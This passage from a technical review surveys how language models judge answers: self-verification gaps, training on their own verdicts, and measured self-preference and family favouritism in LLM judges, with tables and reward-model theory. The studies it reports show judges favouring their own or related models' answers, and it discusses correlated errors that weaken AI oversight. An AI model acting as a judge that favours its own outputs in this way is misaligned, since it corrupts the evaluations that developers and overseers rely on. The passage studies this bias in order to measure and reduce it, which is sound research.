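The gap also depends on how the model is asked to judge answers. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, keeping the fifth of answers to which the model gave the highest probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while a five-round tournament on the same problems raised it by 3.2. For the largest Qwen 2 model, no single method gained more than about 2.5 points, but accepting only answers that passed three different checks gained 3.7. The wording of the instruction also affected how well Gemma 3 27B checked answers to 60 logic puzzles in *On the Generalization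 Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026). Its verdicts were right 68 per cent of the time with an instruction written specially for those puzzles and 90 per cent of the time with a general one. A small gap under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Sudoku and trivia

Sudoku should be an ideal case for a model that checks its own answers, because a full grid is quick to check but nobody knows an efficient way to solve puzzles of arbitrary size. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 solved 8.8 per cent of them, and filtering its answers by its own judgments raised that to 25.8 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1 per cent and gained nothing from filtering. Only the largest models in any family gained much.

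Most of the models that could pick out better answers to word problems couldn't do so for Sudoku, even though checking a Sudoku solution is supposed to be much easier than finding one. Song and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that models have probably seen a lot of mathematics being checked in their pretraining text but very little Sudoku. This seems right insofar as complexity theory describes how effort grows with problem size for a machine that already follows the checking procedure without error, whereas a language model has to have learned the procedure.

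Gains were large on Sudoku, but on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, no model gained as much as one point, and several lost accuracy. The largest Qwen 2 answered 41 per cent correctly, so it had plenty of room to improve. Song and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that a model needs the same fact to answer a question as to check the answer. However, their published results for this task use only the probability of "Correct", which was the less stable method elsewhere.

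### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson and colleagues think the null result depends on when during training one tests a model. They invented 150 facts, such as "the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari", and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure, and to reject a wrong one.

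In every model, recognition came before recall. At one stage, a model could judge whether a proposed cure was correct at well above chance but almost never produced the cure's name. With more training, the two scores usually converged, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models, still had a gap at the end. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. This evidence suggests that the gap between recognizing and recalling facts is real but limited to facts a model has half learned or half forgotten.

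Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models in *Mind the Gap* had already been trained on the Natural Questions facts often enough for the gap to close. An accuracy of 41 per cent doesn't rule that out, since the average could combine facts the model had learned thoroughly with facts missing from its training data. But the experiments also differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while the models in *Mind the Gap* generated their own. A model that answers "London" does so because it assigns London a high probability, which makes it harder for the model to reject that answer. Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering, and a model that judges its own answers in training has to detect its own mistakes.

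They did test commercial models, on closing values of the S&P 500, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The wrong candidates were altered versions of the true figures. Every model scores far higher on recognition than on recall, but guessing alone gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. To allow for this, the last column below gives the score, calculated from the published averages, of a model that recognises only the facts it can recall and guesses on all the others.

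| Model | Recalled (%) | Judged correctly (%) | Expected from recall plus guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |

For the five larger models the fit is within two points, so the averages are little evidence that the models recognise facts they can't recall. There may still be real gaps in places that the averages don't show. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50 per cent of the scores, accepted 80 per cent of the true ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. Its average accuracy in judging scores was therefore 84 per cent, whereas recall plus guessing would give 75. Games of that age are probably half-learned, much as the invented drugs were midway through training.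 If so, worse-than-chance verdicts elsewhere, perhaps on the lottery numbers, must lower the overall average.

More reasoning didn't help much. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, its recall stayed at 45 per cent. It accepted 90 per cent of the true statements instead of 82, but also slightly more of the false ones. The ratio $a/b$, which determines how much a filter gains, stayed at 2.3.

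Some of their other findings would matter for using such a model as a judge. After they retrained the open models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one as well, so a judge in that state would accept both current and outdated answers. The commercial models had a milder version of this problem with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Some of the models often declined to answer questions about facts they didn't know, but none ever declined to judge such a fact.

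### Training on the model's own verdicts

A gap measured by filtering shows that a model's verdicts contain some information, but not how far training can use it. Qi and colleagues tested that with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out from the characters' statements who is which. Puzzles with more characters are harder, and each puzzle has one solution that a program can check.

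The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as good if the model approved it at least 60 per cent of the time, and as bad if the model rejected it at least 60 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues then used DPO to train the model to prefer the good answers to the bad ones. They also tried other thresholds, and repeated the training with correct labels for comparison. In another version, the model wrote feedback on a rejected answer and revised the answer until it approved the result. The last rejected answer and the approved one formed the training pair. All training puzzles had two or three characters, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

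| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts (best threshold) | Own feedback and revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The results in the column for the model's own verdicts are somewhat inflated because they use the best of four thresholds. Training with any of the other three made the smallest model worse than it was before.

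Qi and colleagues conclude that a model must initially solve about 30 per cent of the puzzles for its verdicts to carry more signal than noise. Three models from one family are too few to establish such a threshold very precisely. Qwen2.5 7B, which started at 17 per cent, still gained two points from its own verdicts, compared with 13 from correct labels. Qi and colleagues mention other work in which models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters improved themselves, so the threshold, if there is one, probably depends on the task and the model family.

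In a test of the judges on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, barely distinguished between the two, accepting 16 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. According to the formula above, these rates would raise the larger model's accuracy on the small puzzles from 62 per cent to about 67, and the smaller model's from 21 to 22.

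It may seem surprising that so weak a judge as the 4-billion-parameter model could produce a gain of almost ten points. DPO also uses the rejected answers, and a pair can teach the difference between right and wrong only if it contains one of each. If the acceptance rates are the same for every puzzle, the share of those pairs that the judge puts in the right order is

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)},$$

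which comes to 60 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 52 per cent for the smaller one. The larger model therefore trained on labels that were backwards in about 40 per cent of the cases that mattered, and still got 62 per cent of the improvement that correct labels would have brought. Errors in both directions partly cancel over thousands of pairs. These percentages are rough, since a difference of five answers in 50 could be chance, though Qi and colleagues also found this judge better than chance on the training puzzles.

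A judge used for revision must do more than give a verdict, because its feedback has to help the model correct the answer. After one revision of 100 answers, the 4-billion-parameter model had corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones and made 12 of the 59 right ones wrong. The smallest model made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles, which would explain why it gained nothing from revision. With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model did almost as well as with training on correct labels, although the comparison slightly favors revision because the run with correct labels had no revised answers to learn from.

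### Why the gains stop

Each repetition of the procedure helped less. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0 per cent to 40.7, then 43.3, then 44.1. The answers it could generate are a likelier limit than its judging, since after the first round it accepted 31 of the 50 right answers and only nine of the 50 wrong ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 78.0 per cent at least once before any training and 78.8 per cent after three rounds. Training made it more likely to give solutions it could already reach, but added few new ones. Qi and colleagues don't report the 32-attempt figure for training on correct labels, so it is unclear whether more accurate judging would have added more.

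Song and colleagues saw something similar on word problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts also fell. They attributed this to the model settling on wrong answers that its judge approved. The decline disappeared with correct labels, but not with a much larger, imperfect judge.

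A model trained on its own verdicts fell further behind one trained on correct labels when the training puzzles were harder. Qi and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model for one round on puzzles with two or three characters and tested it on puzzles with six to eight. Its score rose from 10.3 per cent to 17.5 with its own verdicts and to 21.4 with correct labels. They then trained the self-trained model on puzzles with four or five characters. Its score reached 20.6 per cent with its own verdicts and 29.8 with correct labels, widening the gap from about four points to nine.

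The gains were small outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on its own verdicts about 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a reasoning collection that includes proofs and science questions without checkable answers. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 75.8 to 77.4. Doubling the data to 40,000 samples lowered its scores on two of the other tests. The model may have been unable to tell sound arguments from plausible ones, or the training questions may have been a poor match for the tests. Qi and colleagues say they can't separate these two explanations.

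### Low consistency within models, high correlation across them

The judging test on knights and knaves also helps to reconcile these results with the strong correlation that Liu, Liu and Cohan found across models. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma accepted 47 of its 100 answers, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma accepted 31. If the answers were each model's own, as the set-up implies, both models rejected more than half of what they had written, so their consistency was very low. But the larger model was better at solving puzzles (31.0 per cent against 7.8) and slightly better at judging answers (55 correct verdicts against 51), so the two models rank in the same order as generators and as judges.

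Adding the same amount to every model's rate of self-contradiction wouldn't change a correlation across models. The tests also differ in what is judged, since Liu, Liu and Cohan's judges mostly compared answers from other models, often of plainly different quality, while in a consistency test a model judges its own work. High consistency also doesn't imply a high correlation. Models that approved everything they wrote would be perfectly consistent, but their verdicts would be worthless for ranking or training. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to agree with itself therefore also has to check that its verdicts have become more accurate.

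## Measurements of judges favouring their own and similar models' answers

Self-preference is how much a judge favours its own answers beyond what their quality explains, so measuring it requires separate information about quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that even comparing the judge's scores with people's is not enough, because a judge that is lenient towards all answers can look like one that favours its own.

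Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the problem into two parts. Let $A$ be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win. Let $v$ be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when it is better, and $u$ the same probability when it is worse. The judge's vote for itself then exceeds what it deserves by

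$$(1-A)\,u - A\,(1-v).$$

Suppose a model's answer is the better one in 80 per cent of comparisons. The model votes for its own answer in 90 per cent of those cases ($v = 0.9$) and in 40 per cent of the cases where its answer is worse ($u = 0.4$). It then gives itself 80 per cent of the votes, so its overall bias is zero despite the votes for its inferior answers. Researchers therefore look mostly at $u$.

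### Tasks with known answers

On mathematics, factual questions and programming, $u$ can be measured without a second judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues had their eleven judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. On mathematics problems that only one side had solved, Qwen2.5 72B was right in 97 per cent of its votes for itself, and Llama 3.3 70B in 95 per cent. On the other tasks, both were right in 81 to 89 per cent of such votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly favour themselves legitimately.

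That conclusion is less certain because most of the opponents were weaker models. A strong solver that always voted for itself would usually be right against them too. The harmful cases, in which Qwen2.5 72B mostly backed its own wrong answers, are also ambiguous. Those problems were by definition hard for Qwen, so it might have backed any model's wrong answer to them.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this with a control. For each question on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, they found another model's answer that had also lost, and had the judge compare that answer with the reference. They counted as self-preference only how much more the judge favoured its own losing answer than the other model's. They reran four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons. The table shows a few of their results.

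| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer (%) | Excess over another model's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that, on average, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remains after the control. This is a plain average over 50 combinations of judge and task, so judges with a negative excess offset those with a positive one. About half of the experiments still show a statistically significant excess. For Qwen2.5 72B, between 31 and 40 per cent of the measured self-preference remains on each of the three tasks with known answers, although the mathematics result comes from only 20 problems.

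The control has a weakness on open-ended tasks, where two answers can both lose to a reference and still differ a good deal in quality. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, once by requiring the same wrong answer and once by using only models of comparable ability, and got similar but noisier results.

### Requests without a correct answer

For open-ended requests, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three other models as a gold judgment. They chose GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which belong to different families from the judges under test. On 100 pairs the gold verdict agreed with human annotators 74 per cent of the time. Their bias score is the share of comparisons a judge awards to itself minus the share the gold judges award to it. In Bradley–Terry terms, with $\delta$ the true difference in quality and $b$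 the judge's bonus for its own answer, it estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

A fixed bonus for a judge's own answers has less effect on its win rate when the answers differ more in quality. A bonus of 0.5 raises the win rate by 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but by only about two when the judge's answer is already three points better on the same scale as the bonus. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, preferred its own answer in 93.0 per cent of comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold judges preferred it in 92.4 per cent. This small difference could reflect very little bias, or a moderate bias that had little effect because QwQ-32B's answers were usually better anyway.

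Weak judges cause the opposite problem, because a judge that guesses gives itself half of the votes however bad its answers are, and so gets a high bias score. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version only 2.1, which Chen, Wang and colleagues read as a sign that larger models are less biased. The control in the table above supports guessing as the explanation, since Qwen2.5 0.5B gave about half of its vote to its own inferior answers and the same to other models' inferior answers. Larger judges can have negative scores. Qwen2.5 72B awarded itself 52.3 per cent of comparisons, while the gold judges awarded it 54.5 per cent.

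Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores instead and adjusted for them statistically. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness, and the same nine models then rated all the answers. The regression predicts judge $j$'s rating of an answer as

$$\alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d,$$

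where $S$ is the human score, $\delta_j$ allows for a lenient or strict judge, $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows the human scores, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for the quality being rated. The bracketed terms are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the judge's bonus for its own answers and $\lambda_F$ its bonus for its relatives'.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, two older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down, especially for faithfulness. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.9 and 1, but the gap between two strong models could be no larger. Controlling for length hardly changed the bonuses. Noise in the human scores is a more serious problem, because the bonus includes any real difference in quality that the annotators missed.

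In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for quality by pairing equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 models' answers to 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with similarly rated ones from other models, judging each pair in both orders. A model's bias is how often it chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

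LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 per cent of such pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, a bias of −22.9 points. Of all 20 models, eight had a significant positive bias, nine had a significant negative one, and three had almost none. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking picked the better of two plainly unequal answers only 55 and 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance, so their negative bias means little. Of the 13 judges that picked the better answer at least 80 per cent of the time, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four favoured other models' answers by more than eight, and three fell in between. Models that wrote better answers were not reliably less biased as judges.

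Subtracting the baseline only partly removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it removes them. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will choose itself more often, but an arbitrary answer from another model is as likely to be the shorter of its pair as the longer. The measured bias therefore includes any preference that the judge's own writing satisfies. It also depends on the preferences of GPT-5 and Gemini, just as AlignEval's rankings depended on those of its oracle. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate a model's answers, a model that judged its own answers correctly would appear to underrate them.

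### Judges that favour their relatives

Differences in answer quality can also distort measurements of how much judges favour other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compare answers from all four, with no judge scoring its own output. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than other families' answers, while Yi judges gave Yi answers slightly less. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so they compared the support each family's answers received from judges in that family with the support they received from other judges. Qwen answers received 62.0 per cent support from Qwen judges and 54.4 per cent from the others, and Yi answers received 49.7 per cent from Yi judges and 42.1 per cent from the others, a difference of 7.6 points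 in both cases. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

Adjusting for blind human preferences on a subset of 248 pairs did not reduce the effect. The effect may be underestimated, because the judges reversed their verdict on 55.4 per cent of pairs when the answers swapped places, and those pairs count as ties. The average advantage was 21.1 points on the pairs with stable verdicts, but those pairs are a selected group, and far more of them came from Qwen's judges than from Gemma's. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, so Llama ranks lowest or near lowest in both studies.

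Training data can create such a relationship between models with no common ancestor. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflated score a judge gives a model trained on outputs from that judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen without instruction tuning to keep out other models' influence. Each of the three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

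The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a teacher gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates both teachers give that student. A score of 28.7, for example, could mean that each teacher gives its own student about 64 per cent of the wins and the other teacher's student about 36.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 14B, AlpacaEval |
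|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The effect is large in every comparison with Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. The score can't detect a preference that both judges share, so if GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, a judge may favour a student with which it has no declared connection. Because of leakage, a developer who trains on one model's answers and grades the result with the same model will also overstate the gain.

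In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues examined whether judges favour models that behave like them, whatever those models' origin. In Awuni and colleagues' summary, judges favour functionally similar models. One of the judges, Gemma 2 27B, assessed about 8,700 items from each of 38 models.

A measure of similarity based on error overlap has to allow for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions regardless of how their errors overlap. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they match on 68 per cent. If they are instead both wrong on 16 per cent, they match on 92 per cent. Cohen's correction for chance gives $(0.92-0.68)/(1-0.68) = 0.75$ in the second case and zero in the first.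 It also matters whether a generator and its judge make the same mistake, since a judge that is wrong in a different way may still reject the generator's answer.

### Proposed causes

The earliest proposed explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, that the better a model could identify its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. However, when Roytburg and colleagues reran the summarisation tests with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more support than their own. If there is no excess self-preference on those tasks, recognition can't be causing it. The rerun is not decisive, because it relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior and used only a sample of the possible controls. But recognition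 also can't fully explain the results of the family and leakage experiments, where judges favoured answers they hadn't written.

Familiarity could explain why judges favour both their own answers and those of similar models. In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that the judge can easily predict the text. This is usually true of a model's own answers and often true of answers from models in the same family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave each token of an answer from another family. Adding this to their regression cut the family effect by 61 per cent, though they warn against reading that figure as the share of the effect that familiarity causes. Good answers may also be easier to predict, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect of quality as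 well as bias.

Chen, Wang and colleagues obtained better evidence by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in one style, leaving the content much the same. With an "attractive" style, the bias score of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70-billion-parameter version's score fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This suggests that much of the effect depends on how an answer is written, although rewriting may also have narrowed the difference in quality that makes a weak judge's score so high.

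Training on the same data should make models' styles more similar, and researchers have tested how this affects judges' preferences by changing the data. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two different models on the same dataset, both favoured themselves less, as one would expect if their answers had become more alike. Li and colleagues studied leakage, a judge's bias towards student models related to it. They mixed a teacher's answers with human-written ones or with answers from several other models, and leakage rose with the teacher's share. In three model families, the smallest students showed the most leakage, and Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up superficial features such as formatting.

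Studies disagree on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, most of all in models trained to reason at length. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results, with self-preference increasing in several Qwen models. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly. Having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity worked better, reducing the bias of four self-preferring models by an average of 31.5 per cent.

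### Shared and random errors in training

For training, the cause of a judge's error matters less than whether the error repeats. Suppose a generator answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, with random errors. Keeping only the accepted answers multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5. If the generator learned to reproduce those answers exactly, and the judge stayed as accurate, five rounds would raise the generator's accuracy to 88 per cent.

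Suppose the judge shares the generator's misconception on a tenth of the questions, and there accepts 40 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Five rounds would reduce the generator's accuracy on those questions to 12 per cent. If the judge accepted 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones everywhere else, about 90 per cent of its verdicts would be correct, compared with 60 per cent for the random judge, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the damage.

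A judge can also have a consistent bias that the generator doesn't share, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain legal Latin. This bias has no effect at first if the generator never writes legal Latin. But an error that the judge and generator share is already common in the generator's answers, so training rewards it from the first step.

Random errors are not harmless. They slow learning, and they average out only if the generator meets many similar cases. In best-of-N sampling they can also decide the winner, which may be the answer with the luckiest error and not the best one. But more judgments reduce random errors, whereas they only make a shared error more certain. Adding judges helps less if the judges resemble one another. The average of $n$ equally noisy judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$ is as precise as that of

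$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two.

This changes which of the measurements are relevant. In self-rewarding training every answer in a comparison is the judge's own, so a fixed bonus for its own work, like $\gamma_j$ in the regression, cancels out. A liking for familiar text doesn't cancel, because some of the model's answers are more probable than others. If the reward contains a term $c\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ on top of true quality $q$, the exact solution of the standard training objective becomes

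$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1+c/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With $c = \beta$, an answer that was twice as probable as an equally good alternative becomes four times as probable. The model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write, including its usual mistakes.

A judge's preference between models matters more when the training pairs come from several models, because a judge that favours answers from related models will then train the generator to write like those models. The preference also matters when a related model grades the trained generator.

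The control that Roytburg and colleagues use isolates a judge's preference for its own answers. If a judge approves its own wrong answer and another model's equally, the excess is zero, but training on that verdict would still reward the wrong answer. For a developer using the judge in training, the raw 54.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics is therefore more relevant than the corrected 20.0 per cent.

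Most of these studies did not train any models. The leakage and shared-data experiments did, but on written answers, not on a judge's verdicts. To test directly whether shared errors harm training, researchers would need to train copies of one generator with two equally accurate judges, one whose errors overlap with the generator's and one whose errors don't. The outcome isn't obvious, because a reward model from the generator's own lineage can also improve training.

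## Theory: what an evaluator can teach a generator

A model that trains on its own verdicts learns nothing from the outside world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, relate this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a procedure computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then $Z$ can't carry more information about a third quantity $X$ than $Y$ does:

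$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

After a model is trained on its own verdicts, its weights contain no more information about people's preferences than they did before.

Yet training on its own verdicts raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's score on knights-and-knaves puzzles by almost ten points. The inequality allows this because it doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. The number 8,051 completely determines its two prime factors, but most people would need a while to find 83 and 97. Huang and colleagues likewise treat self-improvement as a way to make hidden knowledge easier to use. Self-improvement can't supply a fact that is missing from the weights, but human labels, an unrelated judge, or a person who writes instructions for the judge can.

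DPO trains the generator directly on human labels, so it also isn't obvious what developers gain by first fitting a reward model to those labels.

### How a policy defines a reward

DPO relies on a link between rewards and policies that follows from the exact solution of the standard training objective. Written in full for one prompt, that solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

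where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for the reward,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

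Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The remaining part of each reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference, which is DPO's implicit reward, $s(x,y)$. Fitting $s$ to people's choices trains a reward model and a generator at once, because $\pi$ is the optimal policy for the reward $s$.

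Every language model is a reward model in this narrow sense. Before training, the implicit reward is zero for every answer, and even after training, a high reward doesn't mean that the model is likely to write the answer. Suppose training raises the probability of the looser goldfish poem from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, and lowers that of the rhymed poem from one in a million to one in two million. At $\beta = 1$ the implicit rewards are 4.6 and −0.7, so the model scores the looser poem higher when used as a judge, but it is still 5,000 times more likely to write the rhymed one.

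### Why a separate reward model can still help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model to the labels and then optimising a generator against it produces the same generator as DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The conditions are that the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies define, the generator can represent the best policy, and every stage of training finds its exact optimum.

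In practice the results differ. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text, using one set of human preferences in two ways. The offline version was ordinary DPO. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the generator and used DPO to train it on the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. As graded by GPT-4o, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, even when they used only part of the labelled data. An online round also improved a generator already trained with offline DPO, although the reward model was trained on no new labels.

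Several obvious explanations don't fit these results well. Both versions used the same algorithm, the same number of training steps and the same kind of penalty for moving away from the reference model. Almost tripling the online data with new prompts barely helped, so the number of samples doesn't seem to matter much. An online round on top of DPO still helped when every labelled pair came from a single generator, so the reward model doesn't need unusually varied data.

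Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward is often a simpler function than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, for example, an evaluator only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right turn at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from relatively few examples, so a reward model can learn the rule from limited labels, and reinforcement learning can then find the turns. DPO has to learn all the turns from the labels. In this account, the advantage comes from the reward model, which in effect adds the assumption that simple rewards are more likely to be right. The labels are more useful when that assumption is true.

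The one-to-one match between rewards and policies doesn't rule this out, because converting one into the other is much easier in one direction. Getting the reward from a policy takes a logarithm. To get the policy from a reward, one needs the value of each possible next token $a$ after the text so far, $h$. Leaving out the reference model and setting $\beta = 1$, that value is

$$Q(h,a) = \log\sum_{y\,\text{beginning with}\,h,a} e^{r(y)},$$

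a sum over every way the answer could continue. The policy's next-token probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q}$. DPO has to learn $Q$ from the labels, while a reward model has to learn only $r$.

If this explanation is right, the advantage of a separate reward model should disappear when judging is as complex as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, where there is almost nothing to plan, an online round after DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that essentially counts how many words of a generated summary appear, in order, in a human reference summary. An evaluator needs the reference to compute this score, and anyone who has it can copy it. The online round did not improve the score, although another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

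The ROUGE-L result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the reward model's scores were inaccurate because it learned from rankings based on the reference summaries, not from the summaries themselves. The two-word result is harder to dismiss. Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the generator picked out good summaries about as well as one the generator's size, which suggests that judging ordinary summaries is a fairly simple task.

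### Learning to judge without learning to write

Swamy and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit reward ranked new pairs less accurately than a separate reward model did, and they took this as a sign that DPO has a more complex function to learn. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compare implicit reward models with explicit ones, which can use the same starting model, data and loss but have an extra layer that outputs a score. They reject the idea that the implicit model does worse because it can recognise right answers only by learning to write them.

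Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every right answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale. The implicit reward of every right answer is now exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every wrong one, so the model judges perfectly. But its total probability of writing a right answer has grown by at most the same factor. If $C(x)$ is the set of right answers,

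$$\pi(C(x)|x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x)|x).$$

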